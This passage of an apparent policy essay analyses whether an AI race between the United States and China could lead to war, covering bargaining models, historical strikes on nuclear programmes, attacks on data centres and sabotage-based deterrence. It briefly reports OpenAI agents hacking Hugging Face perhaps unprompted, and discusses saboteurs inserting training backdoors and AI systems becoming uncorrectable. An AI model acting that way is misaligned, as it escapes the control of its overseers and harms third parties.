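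Losses of that kind could hardly justify a nuclear war. In one version of Powell's model, war destroys a share of everything at stake. If that share is a fifth, even a very patient state attacks only if its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than 25 percentage points. If the share is more than a third, a state with an even chance of winning never attacks, because its chance can fall by at most 50 points. A nuclear war would surely destroy more than a third of what either country values. The case for expecting war over AI therefore depends heavily on the rival fearing for its survival.

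Katzke and Futerman think Beijing and Moscow have reason for that fear. They point to Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", in which China would meet the fate of the Soviet Union. Nuclear weapons normally protect a declining state from such a fate, because it can threaten to use them later and so does not have to fight now. If its leaders thought superintelligence would make that threat ineffective, waiting would look far more dangerous. In the model, the declining state's decision depends on whether it believes this.

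The rival would still have to expect to survive its own attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that provoking full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for China as letting the United States win. They suggest that China might instead attack only data centres and chip factories, using cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, in the hope that the war would stay limited. In the example above, this means believing that e is below 21 percent, but they don't estimate e. They cite a war game about an AI race in which players who had fallen behind regularly went to war. Researchers disagree widely about whether real governments would do the same. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, are among the most sceptical.

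A long race could also give the leading country a motive to start a war. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or end in dictatorship. He wrote that the country might then have to ask whether it had a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment. A race that costs trillions of dollars and has no clear end could tempt the leading country in the same way.

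Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but that is hard when the project needs enormous data centres, vast amounts of power and thousands of staff. Or rivals might think they can still win. This third case is closest to the situation in 2026, when the best published Chinese models are only months behind. Such a narrow gap makes a preventive attack less tempting, but it also leaves the leader little time to make its systems safe. Espionage poses a similar dilemma. If spies steal American models, China stays in the race, but security good enough to stop them gives China more reason to attack.

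### Whether the leader could share the gains

Offering rivals a better deal may not prevent war, because the leader could break the deal once power has shifted. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want the winner to share the benefits of AI. In the example with a fall of 0.4, the rising state could keep the peace by handing over the whole prize this year and a third of it every year afterwards. But after the shift, the declining state could gain nothing by fighting, so the rising state could stop the yearly transfers whenever it liked.

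AI might make the payments easier to afford. If it made the prize ten times as large from the second year on, and an attack would prevent that growth, about 3 percent of the new total would be enough. A government might well keep paying such a small share to protect its reputation or avoid trouble. But the rival fears for its survival, and money and medicines would not protect it if that government changed its mind.

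One remedy Fearon mentions is for the rising state to give away some of its new strength, as European states sometimes did when they let others make matching gains after a war. For AI, this would mean sharing advanced chips or models so that the rival's chance of winning a war fell by, say, 0.05 rather than 0.3. The advocates of a decisive lead propose the opposite. Amodei would deny China chips, and Aschenbrenner would have other countries give up their superintelligence projects.

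Finland faced a similar demand in 1939, when Stalin asked for some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two sides ended up in a war that both had wanted to avoid. A country that gave up its superintelligence project would lose far more future bargaining power than Finland would have lost by giving up the islands.

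### Whether the leader could bind itself

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it had the power to. They give two reasons why this is hard. First, penalties that look large today may look trivial to a country with overwhelming power and a much richer economy. Second, even if American leaders are sincere, they may change their minds once they are able to dominate their rivals, or voters may replace them with people who want to.

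Patell and Guest show in a formal model that a public promise works only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain by using its advantage. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation. But American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments would have few ways left to punish a dominant country. Making sacrifices in advance to show peaceful intent is no more convincing, because an aggressive government would gladly make them too, since it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack before it is ready.

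The United States could instead keep many of its AI chips as collateral in a country it does not control, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Unlike a sum of money, the chips could stay there indefinitely without going to waste, because the United States could use them remotely. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough to deter an attack, and a country strong enough to overrun its rivals might be able to take them back by force.

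Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that AGI could help governments make binding commitments. Patell and Guest describe some ways this might work, such as weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. A weapon that fires only within a given area is the easiest case, because it only has to detect its location. Recognising aggression is much harder, and both the weapon's owner and its enemies would have reasons to fool it. Developers also cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably.

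Rivals would have to check that the AI systems they had inspected were unchanged and that no others were running in a secret data centre. They would also need to know that a system that refused to help with conquest would not build a successor that agreed to, or invent something that looked harmless but that the armed forces could use for conquest without the system's help. One answer is to make each system pass its restrictions on to the next, in a form that nobody can remove. Patell and Guest warn that this would itself be dangerous, because the ability to change an AI system's goals is an important safeguard against accidents. A commitment strong enough to prevent a war could make loss of control more likely, because developers might be unable to correct a system that had badly designed restrictions or other goals they had not intended.

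Katzke and Futerman conclude that no realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. They propose that states agree not to build superintelligence at all and check that everyone complies. Such an agreement is easier to trust than a promise to use power with restraint, which a government can break overnight. Building a superintelligence would probably take large data centres that other states can see from space. Compliance would be harder to check if developers learned to train such a system on modest numbers of chips or on computers spread across many sites.

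Patell and Guest are more hopeful about restraint because they think rivals are likely to be unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use the advantage against them. If so, a commitment does not have to be perfect. In the example, a commitment that cut the rival's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 5 percent would lower the highest risk of nuclear war worth taking from 21 to 7.5 percent. The commitment might not have to be permanent either, if the rival expected to catch up.

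Governments could start with ordinary political measures. Patell and Guest suggest regular diplomacy, published rules for how the government uses AI, and a stronger role for Congress in decisions to strike first. A law giving Congress that role would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. A first strike by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Some of these measures could also backfire. If the Pentagon announced special rules for secret weapons derived from AI, rivals might conclude that it was about to acquire them.

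## Whether a state would attack a rival's AI programme

No country has yet gone to war to stop another from building AGI. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, because there too the attacker could see that its rival would soon be far more dangerous, and it had little reason to trust the rival's promises. Governments have repeatedly had to decide whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme since 1945, and they have bombed the programmes of weak states but not those of great powers.

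### The Soviet Union and China

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and some Americans wanted to keep it that way by force. They feared that a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would dominate Europe and eventually be able to devastate American cities. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic bombs.

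President Truman never ordered an attack on the Soviet Union. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty two years later, too few to be sure of defeating so large a country, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. His government also thought it had more time. In July 1949, the CIA judged that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. In 1950, NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy, rejected a surprise attack on the grounds that it probably would not force a surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant. The Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of warheads, and the two countries came close to war over Cuba in 1962, but neither attacked the other.

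The United States again considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme when China was close to a bomb. President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would be reckless and would dominate its neighbours. In July 1963, he had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested. American officials studied air strikes, sabotage and a raid by troops from Taiwan. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a few Chinese bombs would barely change the balance of power, and that a strike might miss important sites and would only delay the programme. President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided in September 1964 against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after that.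 American analysts had expected the first bomb to contain plutonium, but the Chinese had used enriched uranium, so bombing the suspected site of a plutonium reactor would not have stopped the test.

By 1969, China had a small nuclear arsenal, and its troops were fighting Soviet troops along their border. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. The Soviet leaders may have meant the question mainly as a threat. They did not attack, and China agreed to talks that autumn. No government is known to have come closer to a preventive strike on the nuclear programme of a state that already had the bomb.

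### Iraq, Syria and Iran

Some weaker countries have had their nuclear facilities attacked. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs to drop on Israel. He wanted to act before the reactor started up, since bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Iraq was at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, and the United States delayed a delivery of fighter aircraft to Israel for a few months.

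Iraq then built a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which lasted until the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid turned a half-hearted effort into a determined one. Defenders of the raid reply that without it, Iraq might have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait.

Israel struck again on 6 September 2007, bombing a reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it for Israel. American intelligence agencies were sure that the building was a reactor but much less sure that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, was not willing to wait. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, which allowed Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to play it down and avoid retaliating. Syria levelled the site and,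 as far as outsiders know, never rebuilt the reactor.

Iran was a harder target because it had many sites, some deep underground. By 2025, it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon, but Israel's government feared that it could build one quickly and attacked on 13 June. The United States joined nine days later and dropped fourteen of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on two enrichment plants. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set the programme back by up to two years. International inspectors could not establish what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

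The ceasefire lasted about eight months. In 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader (AFP, *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war*, 2026). Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and struck targets across the Gulf. A government that bombs a programme to delay it by two years has to decide what to do when the two years are over, or sooner if it doubts that the bombs worked.

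### Which precedent fits the United States and China

Well-known raids alone could mislead, because decisions not to attack are easier to forget. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) collects every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tests statistically which conditions made either more likely. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation appeared to hold states back. States were more likely to attack, and would accept serious consequences, when they believed that the other country might use nuclear weapons or become aggressive in other ways. The version published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2010 identifies three things that add to this fear: past violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in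 the country seeking nuclear weapons, and clashing foreign-policy interests.

From the American point of view, China meets all three conditions. It fought the United States in Korea, is at odds with it over Taiwan, and is a one-party state. But the dataset covers attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so the finding about retaliation applies to countries that could respond only with conventional weapons. It does not show that leaders would be equally undeterred if they risked losing their own cities. The dataset also counts attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out, and the American plans of 1963 and 1964 show that a government can study an attack at length without going ahead.

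An attack by either the United States or China on the other's AI programme would therefore have more in common with the Soviet threat of 1969 than with the raid on Osirak. The record of restraint towards great powers is reassuring, but it consists of very few cases, from a period when states could accept the consequences of waiting. Robert Johnson could tell his superiors that the United States would keep its superiority even if China had a few bombs, but no adviser in Beijing could say the same about China's position if an American superintelligence might disarm it. In the bargaining model, a state would lose far more by attacking a nuclear power than Israel did by attacking Iraq, but it might also lose far more by waiting.

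### When leaders might choose to attack

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which the arrival of AGI might lead to a preventive attack, and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter (*Import AI 430*, 2025), they think the decision to attack depends on four things: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, quickly and for good. It is smaller if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a country that is behind can hope to catch up.

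They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The first country to have AGI would know that it was possible, and might have new weapons and defences that made an attack safer. So the leader may be as dangerous as the country behind it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, but it had few bombs and the Soviet army threatened Western Europe. A country with a monopoly on AGI might be less constrained.

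Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that either state would attack. One is that nobody has seen a superintelligence, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction until it is too late to strike. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", but he may have been thinking mostly about exports and jobs. China's leaders also seem to have other priorities. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley.

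This protection would disappear if leaders changed their minds about AI. Clark points out that the RAND findings imply that explaining to leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack. A RAND exercise suggests that he is right to worry. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive American response, one that would bypass the government's usual procedures. The participants bore none of the consequences of their choices, but the exercise shows how much a government's response can depend on what officials believe about the technology.

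Visible signs of an intelligence explosion could change those beliefs quickly. METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled is hardly alarming by itself. But if the next estimates were four and then eight times the old pace, and American companies stopped releasing their best models at the same time, Chinese intelligence would have a much stronger case to put to its leaders. Spies might also report that an AI system was designing its own successors, or that the Pentagon was testing weapons that its engineers could not have designed alone.

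The signs could also be ambiguous. Stokes warns that AGI may arrive gradually and without an observable threshold. A government could then miss the moment, or mistake an ordinary burst of progress for an intelligence explosion. Its evidence would be weaker than Israel's in 2007, when the building was clearly a reactor.

Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, since a data centre that trains an AI model may also run a bank's payment system. They answer this objection by citing the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union put missiles within easy range of American cities. But Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes some of his advisers wanted, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. A state worried about its rival's AI would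 probably also look for something short of bombing. Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place to apply pressure, and Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

Some people in Washington already want to plan for an attack. Stokes wants the government to rehearse when and how it might step in to keep China from reaching AGI, and to consider strikes on Chinese data centres as one option. He recognises that such strikes could start a general war. William Hartung, who studies arms policy at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the idea of bombing data centres for what they might be used for in the future "the height of recklessness". A Chinese official who read the proposal might reasonably conclude that China should protect its data centres and prepare its own strikes.

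### What a strike would achieve

Even a successful strike might not stop an AI programme for long. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models how much time an attacker would gain by destroying a rival's computing power. The model forecasts how many AI chips each country will have and how fast its software will improve. It then removes some of the target's chips, and in some versions the factories that make them, and calculates how much later the target would reach superintelligence. In the model, the delay is usually between one and five years, but never more than three for a strike in the last year before superintelligence.

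Destroying data centres alone achieves little, because new chips are arriving so quickly. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and its total doubles every year, so its suppliers will deliver 100 more units in the coming year and 200 the year after. A strike that destroys 90 units leaves it with 10. A year later it has 110 units, more than before the attack. After two years it has 310 units, compared with 400 without the strike, which puts it about four months behind where it would have been.

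Attacking the chip factories would do much more damage. There are fewer than ten or so of the most advanced factories and the plants that package their chips, and *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates that losing them would remove over 90 percent of new computing power for years. However, most of the plants that supply American companies are in Taiwan, so attacking them to slow American AI would also mean attacking Taiwan. A strike on factories would work best early, before the target country has installed the chips it needs. But leaders would be least willing to risk a war at that stage, because there would be no clear sign of superintelligence yet. By the time the evidence convinced them, a strike would be too late to have much effect.

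The attacked state would also respond, perhaps by seizing most of the surviving chips and giving them to its leading developer. Suppose that developer had been using 25 of the country's 100 units, and an attack destroyed 70. If the government gave the developer 90 percent of the remaining 30, it would have 27, slightly more than before. In the full model, this response almost cancels the effect of a combined strike on data centres and factories, and a weaker strike can speed the leading developer up. The seizure would also turn a company-led race into a national project at once.

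An attacker gains the most time in the model by continuing to bomb new data centres as they open, but that would be an open-ended air campaign against a nuclear power. These figures depend on uncertain forecasts of chip production and software progress, and the model covers only computing power. An attacker might instead kill researchers or cut off electricity, which could cause longer delays and would be at least as likely to start a wider war.

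China has the stronger motive to attack, but an attack would be harder for it than for the United States. It would have to destroy many more sites, most of them across an ocean, with armed forces less able to fight far from home. It would also damage its own AI programme by cutting off the Nvidia chips that it still imports or smuggles. The United States' greater ability to attack fits the RAND finding that a leader protecting its monopoly is more likely to attack than its rival.

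In a single raid on Osirak, Israel destroyed a reactor that was the main asset of Iraq's nuclear programme and that Iraq could not easily replace. An AI programme has no single asset like this. Its developers can keep copies of a model's weights in many places, and they would keep what they have learned about training even if a strike destroyed all their chips. A strike that delays the programme by two years might still appeal to leaders who otherwise expect to lose everything, especially if they think they can use the time to catch up or negotiate. For other leaders, the delay would not be worth the risk of nuclear war.

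### Data centres in recent wars

Data centres are easy to damage. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, writes that they are vulnerable because they are very large, cannot move, and have systems that depend on one another. Winter-Levy has pointed out that an attacker can shut down a whole site without hitting the chips, by destroying some of the cooling equipment, which usually stands outside.

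Armed forces have begun to attack data centres. Microsoft reported that a Ukrainian government data centre was among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles in 2022. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) gives a conservative count of 27 attacks worldwide by 17 October 2026.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes knocked out two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirates region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon keeps these groups apart so that a fire or power cut in one does not affect the others, but an enemy can attack several at once. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps went down across the region. In September, Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had kept only at two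 of the damaged sites, though most customers had restored their services from copies elsewhere.

The Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because such centres supported the enemy's armed forces and intelligence services. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US military does run some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's model Claude, which it uses for some intelligence tasks. It is unclear whether the attack interrupted any of this work.

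In October 2026, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones. The attack disrupted email, payments and navigation in Russia. The sites also held Yandex's three supercomputers, whose American chips Russia will struggle to replace. A few days later, Ukraine hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, was building. The historian OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects states to treat data centres as legitimate targets from now on, even in conflicts short of war.

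Russia's thousands of nuclear weapons did not deter Ukraine, which has none, from attacking Yandex. This weakens the idea that nobody would dare to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. But Russia and Ukraine had been at war for more than four years, and Russia had already attacked Ukraine's data centres. Amazon is an American company, but the sites that were hit were in other countries, and the United States had helped to start the war in which they were attacked. No state in these cases started a war to stop a leading AI programme. The attacks show that data centres are vulnerable and that states at war will hit them, but they are much weaker evidence about whether China or the United States would strike first in peacetime.

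### Dispersal and hardening

An attack is less tempting if it is unlikely to work. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AI development across "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers". *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, would make resilience central to American strategy, with the United States preparing to withstand shocks on the way to AGI rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

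Companies have been putting most of their new chips into ever larger sites, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly and because one big site is easier to supply with power than many small ones. If this continues, a few dozen sites will hold most of each country's computing power. Dispersing the chips would be expensive and would slow a developer somewhat, so a company in a close race has little reason to do it unless the government pays or insists.

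Hardening data centres also has limits. Fences and guards stop intruders but not drones, and Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, has suggested that data centres in the Middle East may need missile defences. Burying a large AI site would protect it better, but its cooling system would still have to release a great deal of heat above ground. Large sites are also hard to defend against small, cheap drones, and the Stargate campus planned in Abu Dhabi was originally meant to cover ten square miles. The Emirates are reportedly reconsidering the project after the Iranian attacks.

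If both countries protected their data centres well, each would have less hope of stopping the other by force and less reason to strike early. They would also find it harder to agree on a halt, because inspectors can find a few giant campuses much more easily than hundreds of small or buried sites.

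## Sabotage, misjudged strength and escalation by accident

A war over AI could also begin without any government deciding to start one. Even if the United States and China each refused to bomb the other's data centres, they might still hack them, hide their own progress, and put their forces on alert when the other side did the same. Any of these steps could look like preparation for an attack. Sabotage is a likely first step, because states already break into each other's networks in peacetime and rarely go to war over it.

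### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people hope that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state has reason to stop a rival that is close to superintelligence, because the rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system and will endanger everyone if it doesn't. Any state that makes a bid for dominance should therefore expect rivals to attack its project, and they hope this will keep states from trying.

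The possible attacks escalate in steps. Spies first find out what the rival is building. Hackers or insiders then secretly spoil its training runs so that its models turn out worse. Open cyberattacks come next, for instance on cooling systems or power plants, followed by physical strikes on data centres. The final step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Moving up one step at a time gives the rival a chance to back down.

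For this arrangement to be stable, each side has to see what the other is doing, be able to damage it, and know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to discuss their escalation ladders openly, build data centres far from cities, and let each other inspect them. An AI system could examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied, which would protect the rival's secrets. Hendrycks thinks the clearest red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human help. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because rivals would easily find its data centres and sabotage them.

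The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on the threat to attack first rather than to retaliate after an attack. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of the Cold War. He says peace lasted then because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to stay ready to do so.

### Whether the threat would work

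Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had already criticised MAIM in March 2025. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have good enough intelligence to know when to strike. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could also block the strike, which gives it a reason to hurry. There may be fewer targets than they suppose, since a few dozen campuses could soon hold most of each country's computing power. Their point about timing is harder to answer, because each government would be watching for a moment that nobody has defined. The three researchers feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

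In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis checks the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered him and other critics in AI Frontiers that September.

| Condition | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | Automated research may be so close to superintelligence that the line comes too late | Most forecasts leave months or years, and inspections could support earlier lines |
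| Outsiders can monitor the line | AI improves gradually and across the board, in ways that even its developers fail to predict | States could combine spying with inspections |
| Both sides understand the line | A rival can advance in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack | Vague threats can deter, and early sabotage sends a message |
| The threatening state is able to carry out its threat | Sabotage slows AI development without stopping it | Data centres and chip supplies are fragile, and protecting them would take a lot of time and effort |
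| It is willing to carry it out | Open attacks risk a wider war | Small attacks can show resolve before large ones |
| The harm outweighs what the rival hopes to gain | A delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance | Sabotage can still steer a rival towards less dangerous methods |
| The rival weighs costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may lead governments to take extreme risks | Nuclear deterrence has survived imperfect rationality |

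Much depends on whether sabotage can stop a programme or only delay it. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. An AI developer that discovers a spoiled training run can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. If it loses two weeks this way every three months, it is slowed by about 15 percent, or a little under two months a year. No government would give up a bid for dominance because of that delay, although two months is a lot to a company that is only three months ahead.

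Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful without stopping every such bid. Sabotage would still raise the costs of a rival that carried on, reveal its intentions, and discourage it from handing research over to AI. They also doubt that any state would carry on in the face of such a response. But a policy that only slowed a determined rival would be much less reassuring than one that made it give up, because it would leave the two states attacking each other's most valuable projects for years.

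Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could demand inspections by threatening sabotage. Abecassis replies that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to respond to something it cannot yet see. It could threaten other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, and a government might well fight rather than give in.

The United States could also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar warnings from American generals as evidence that vague red lines work, since nobody has taken down the American power grid. But the same warnings would also discourage attacks on the power plants that supply American data centres. If China believes the warnings,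 it has good reason not to go beyond secret sabotage. If China doesn’t believe them, they are poor evidence that vague threats deter.

In his later review of the MAIM debate for IAPS, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplied together, these give MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working. The same estimates imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. Each government would then consider a stronger attack, though war would not have to follow. The figures are one researcher's guesses, and he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response.

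States might sabotage each other even if both would be better off without it. Suppose each gets 4 if neither interferes and 2 if both do, while a state that sabotages an unsuspecting rival gets 5 and leaves the rival with 1. Sabotage then gives a state a better result whatever its rival does. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as this kind of game, a prisoner's dilemma, and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Playing such a game repeatedly often makes cooperation easier, because each player can punish the other in the next round. In this model, repetition makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. A player who might be defenceless by the next round can't count on being able to punish a rival then.

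Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and make its data centres and other infrastructure harder to disable. He calls this "Resilient Equilibrium", and it closely resembles the strategy of Frelinger and Mueller, who also want to make the AI industry resilient. Mazarr admits that promises between such distrustful states would not be enough. His plan also relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country pulls away. He thinks this is likely, and notes that Chinese experts mostly see a long competition in which using AI well matters as much as having the best model. If they came to expect a sudden leap, they would value a promise of restraint much less.

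### How sabotage could get out of hand

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because a project that expects sabotage from somewhere will still be cautious. But containing the consequences does depend on knowing who was responsible, and large training runs can fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose American analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that China is tampering with a run. The run has a 60 percent chance of failing if China is tampering with it and a 10 percent chance if not. When the run fails, the analysts should raise their estimate of tampering to 60 percent. If the American government retaliated after every such failure, it would punish China for an accident in two cases out of five.

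A country whose AI is sabotaged could also blame the wrong country. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has little hope of competing. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an AI system could imitate another country's coding style, or carry out an attack with no clear operator. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, which suggests that an attack might even come from a system that nobody had told to attack.

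Sabotage could also make AI more dangerous. Delaney mentions that attackers might insert a backdoor during training, or just claim to have inserted one. A real backdoor would let them change how the finished model behaves. Developers who discovered the tampering would lose trust in their model. If developers didn't notice it, they might deploy a system with goals they didn't intend. A company that had lost months to sabotage would also be under pressure to make up the time by testing less.

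### Misjudged strength

Two states may fight because both expect to win. In Fearon's example of the $100, where each player pays $20 to fight, the players can easily arrange peace if they agree on the odds. But if each believes it would win 75 percent of the time, each expects $55 from fighting, and no division of $100 can give them both that much. Even moderate errors can prevent a deal, because none is possible once the players' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 percent.

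AI makes such errors more likely. During the Cold War, each superpower could count the other's missile silos in satellite photographs. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count this way and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so governments may reach quite different conclusions about who is stronger. A government may also go into a crisis without knowing that its rival has already broken into its networks.

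Strength in AI is also difficult to show off the way states parade missiles. If the United States revealed how its AI could break into Chinese networks, China would repair the flaws. A leading state that fears a preventive attack also has reason to look weaker than it is, so Chinese analysts who find no sign of a breakthrough cannot rule one out. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will see how far their rivals have come and recognise the threshold of superintelligence in advance.

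Secrecy also worsens the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. An American company might guard its models more closely just to keep them from terrorists. Beijing would then lose sight of those models and could see this as the start of a secret bid for dominance. If China responded by moving its own data centres underground, Washington could draw the same conclusion. Software that finds flaws in a country's own networks creates a similar problem, because it can also find flaws in other countries' networks.

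Hendrycks and colleagues therefore consider it much less important for AI companies to keep out a superpower's spies than to keep out terrorists and disloyal employees. Security that weak would let rivals see what the companies were doing, but also steal their models. That might suit a country content to stay level with its rivals, but a country that wanted a decisive lead would be giving it away. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite course, in which the United States hardens its data centres, hides its progress and threatens massive retaliation. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

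Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is itself dangerous because states may misjudge each other, and that getting through it sooner could make their relations more stable. A shorter period would leave less time for mistakes, but it would also shift power faster, and the bargaining model suggests that governments need time to adjust their deals as power shifts. Kreps's argument is most convincing if both countries reach AGI together, which nobody can count on in a race.

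### Taiwan and the pressure of a crisis

These misjudgements would be most dangerous during a crisis over something else, most obviously over Taiwan. China claims the island, and the United States has deliberately left unclear whether it would fight to defend it. Because Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips, a Chinese blockade would threaten the American lead in AI even if Beijing's aims were purely territorial. American leaders who thought that lead decisive would find it harder to wait and negotiate. Export controls add to the problem, because the fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it would lose if a war stopped production.

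A war over Taiwan could spread to the two countries' AI programmes. Delaney observes that Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less far-fetched once China and the United States were at war.

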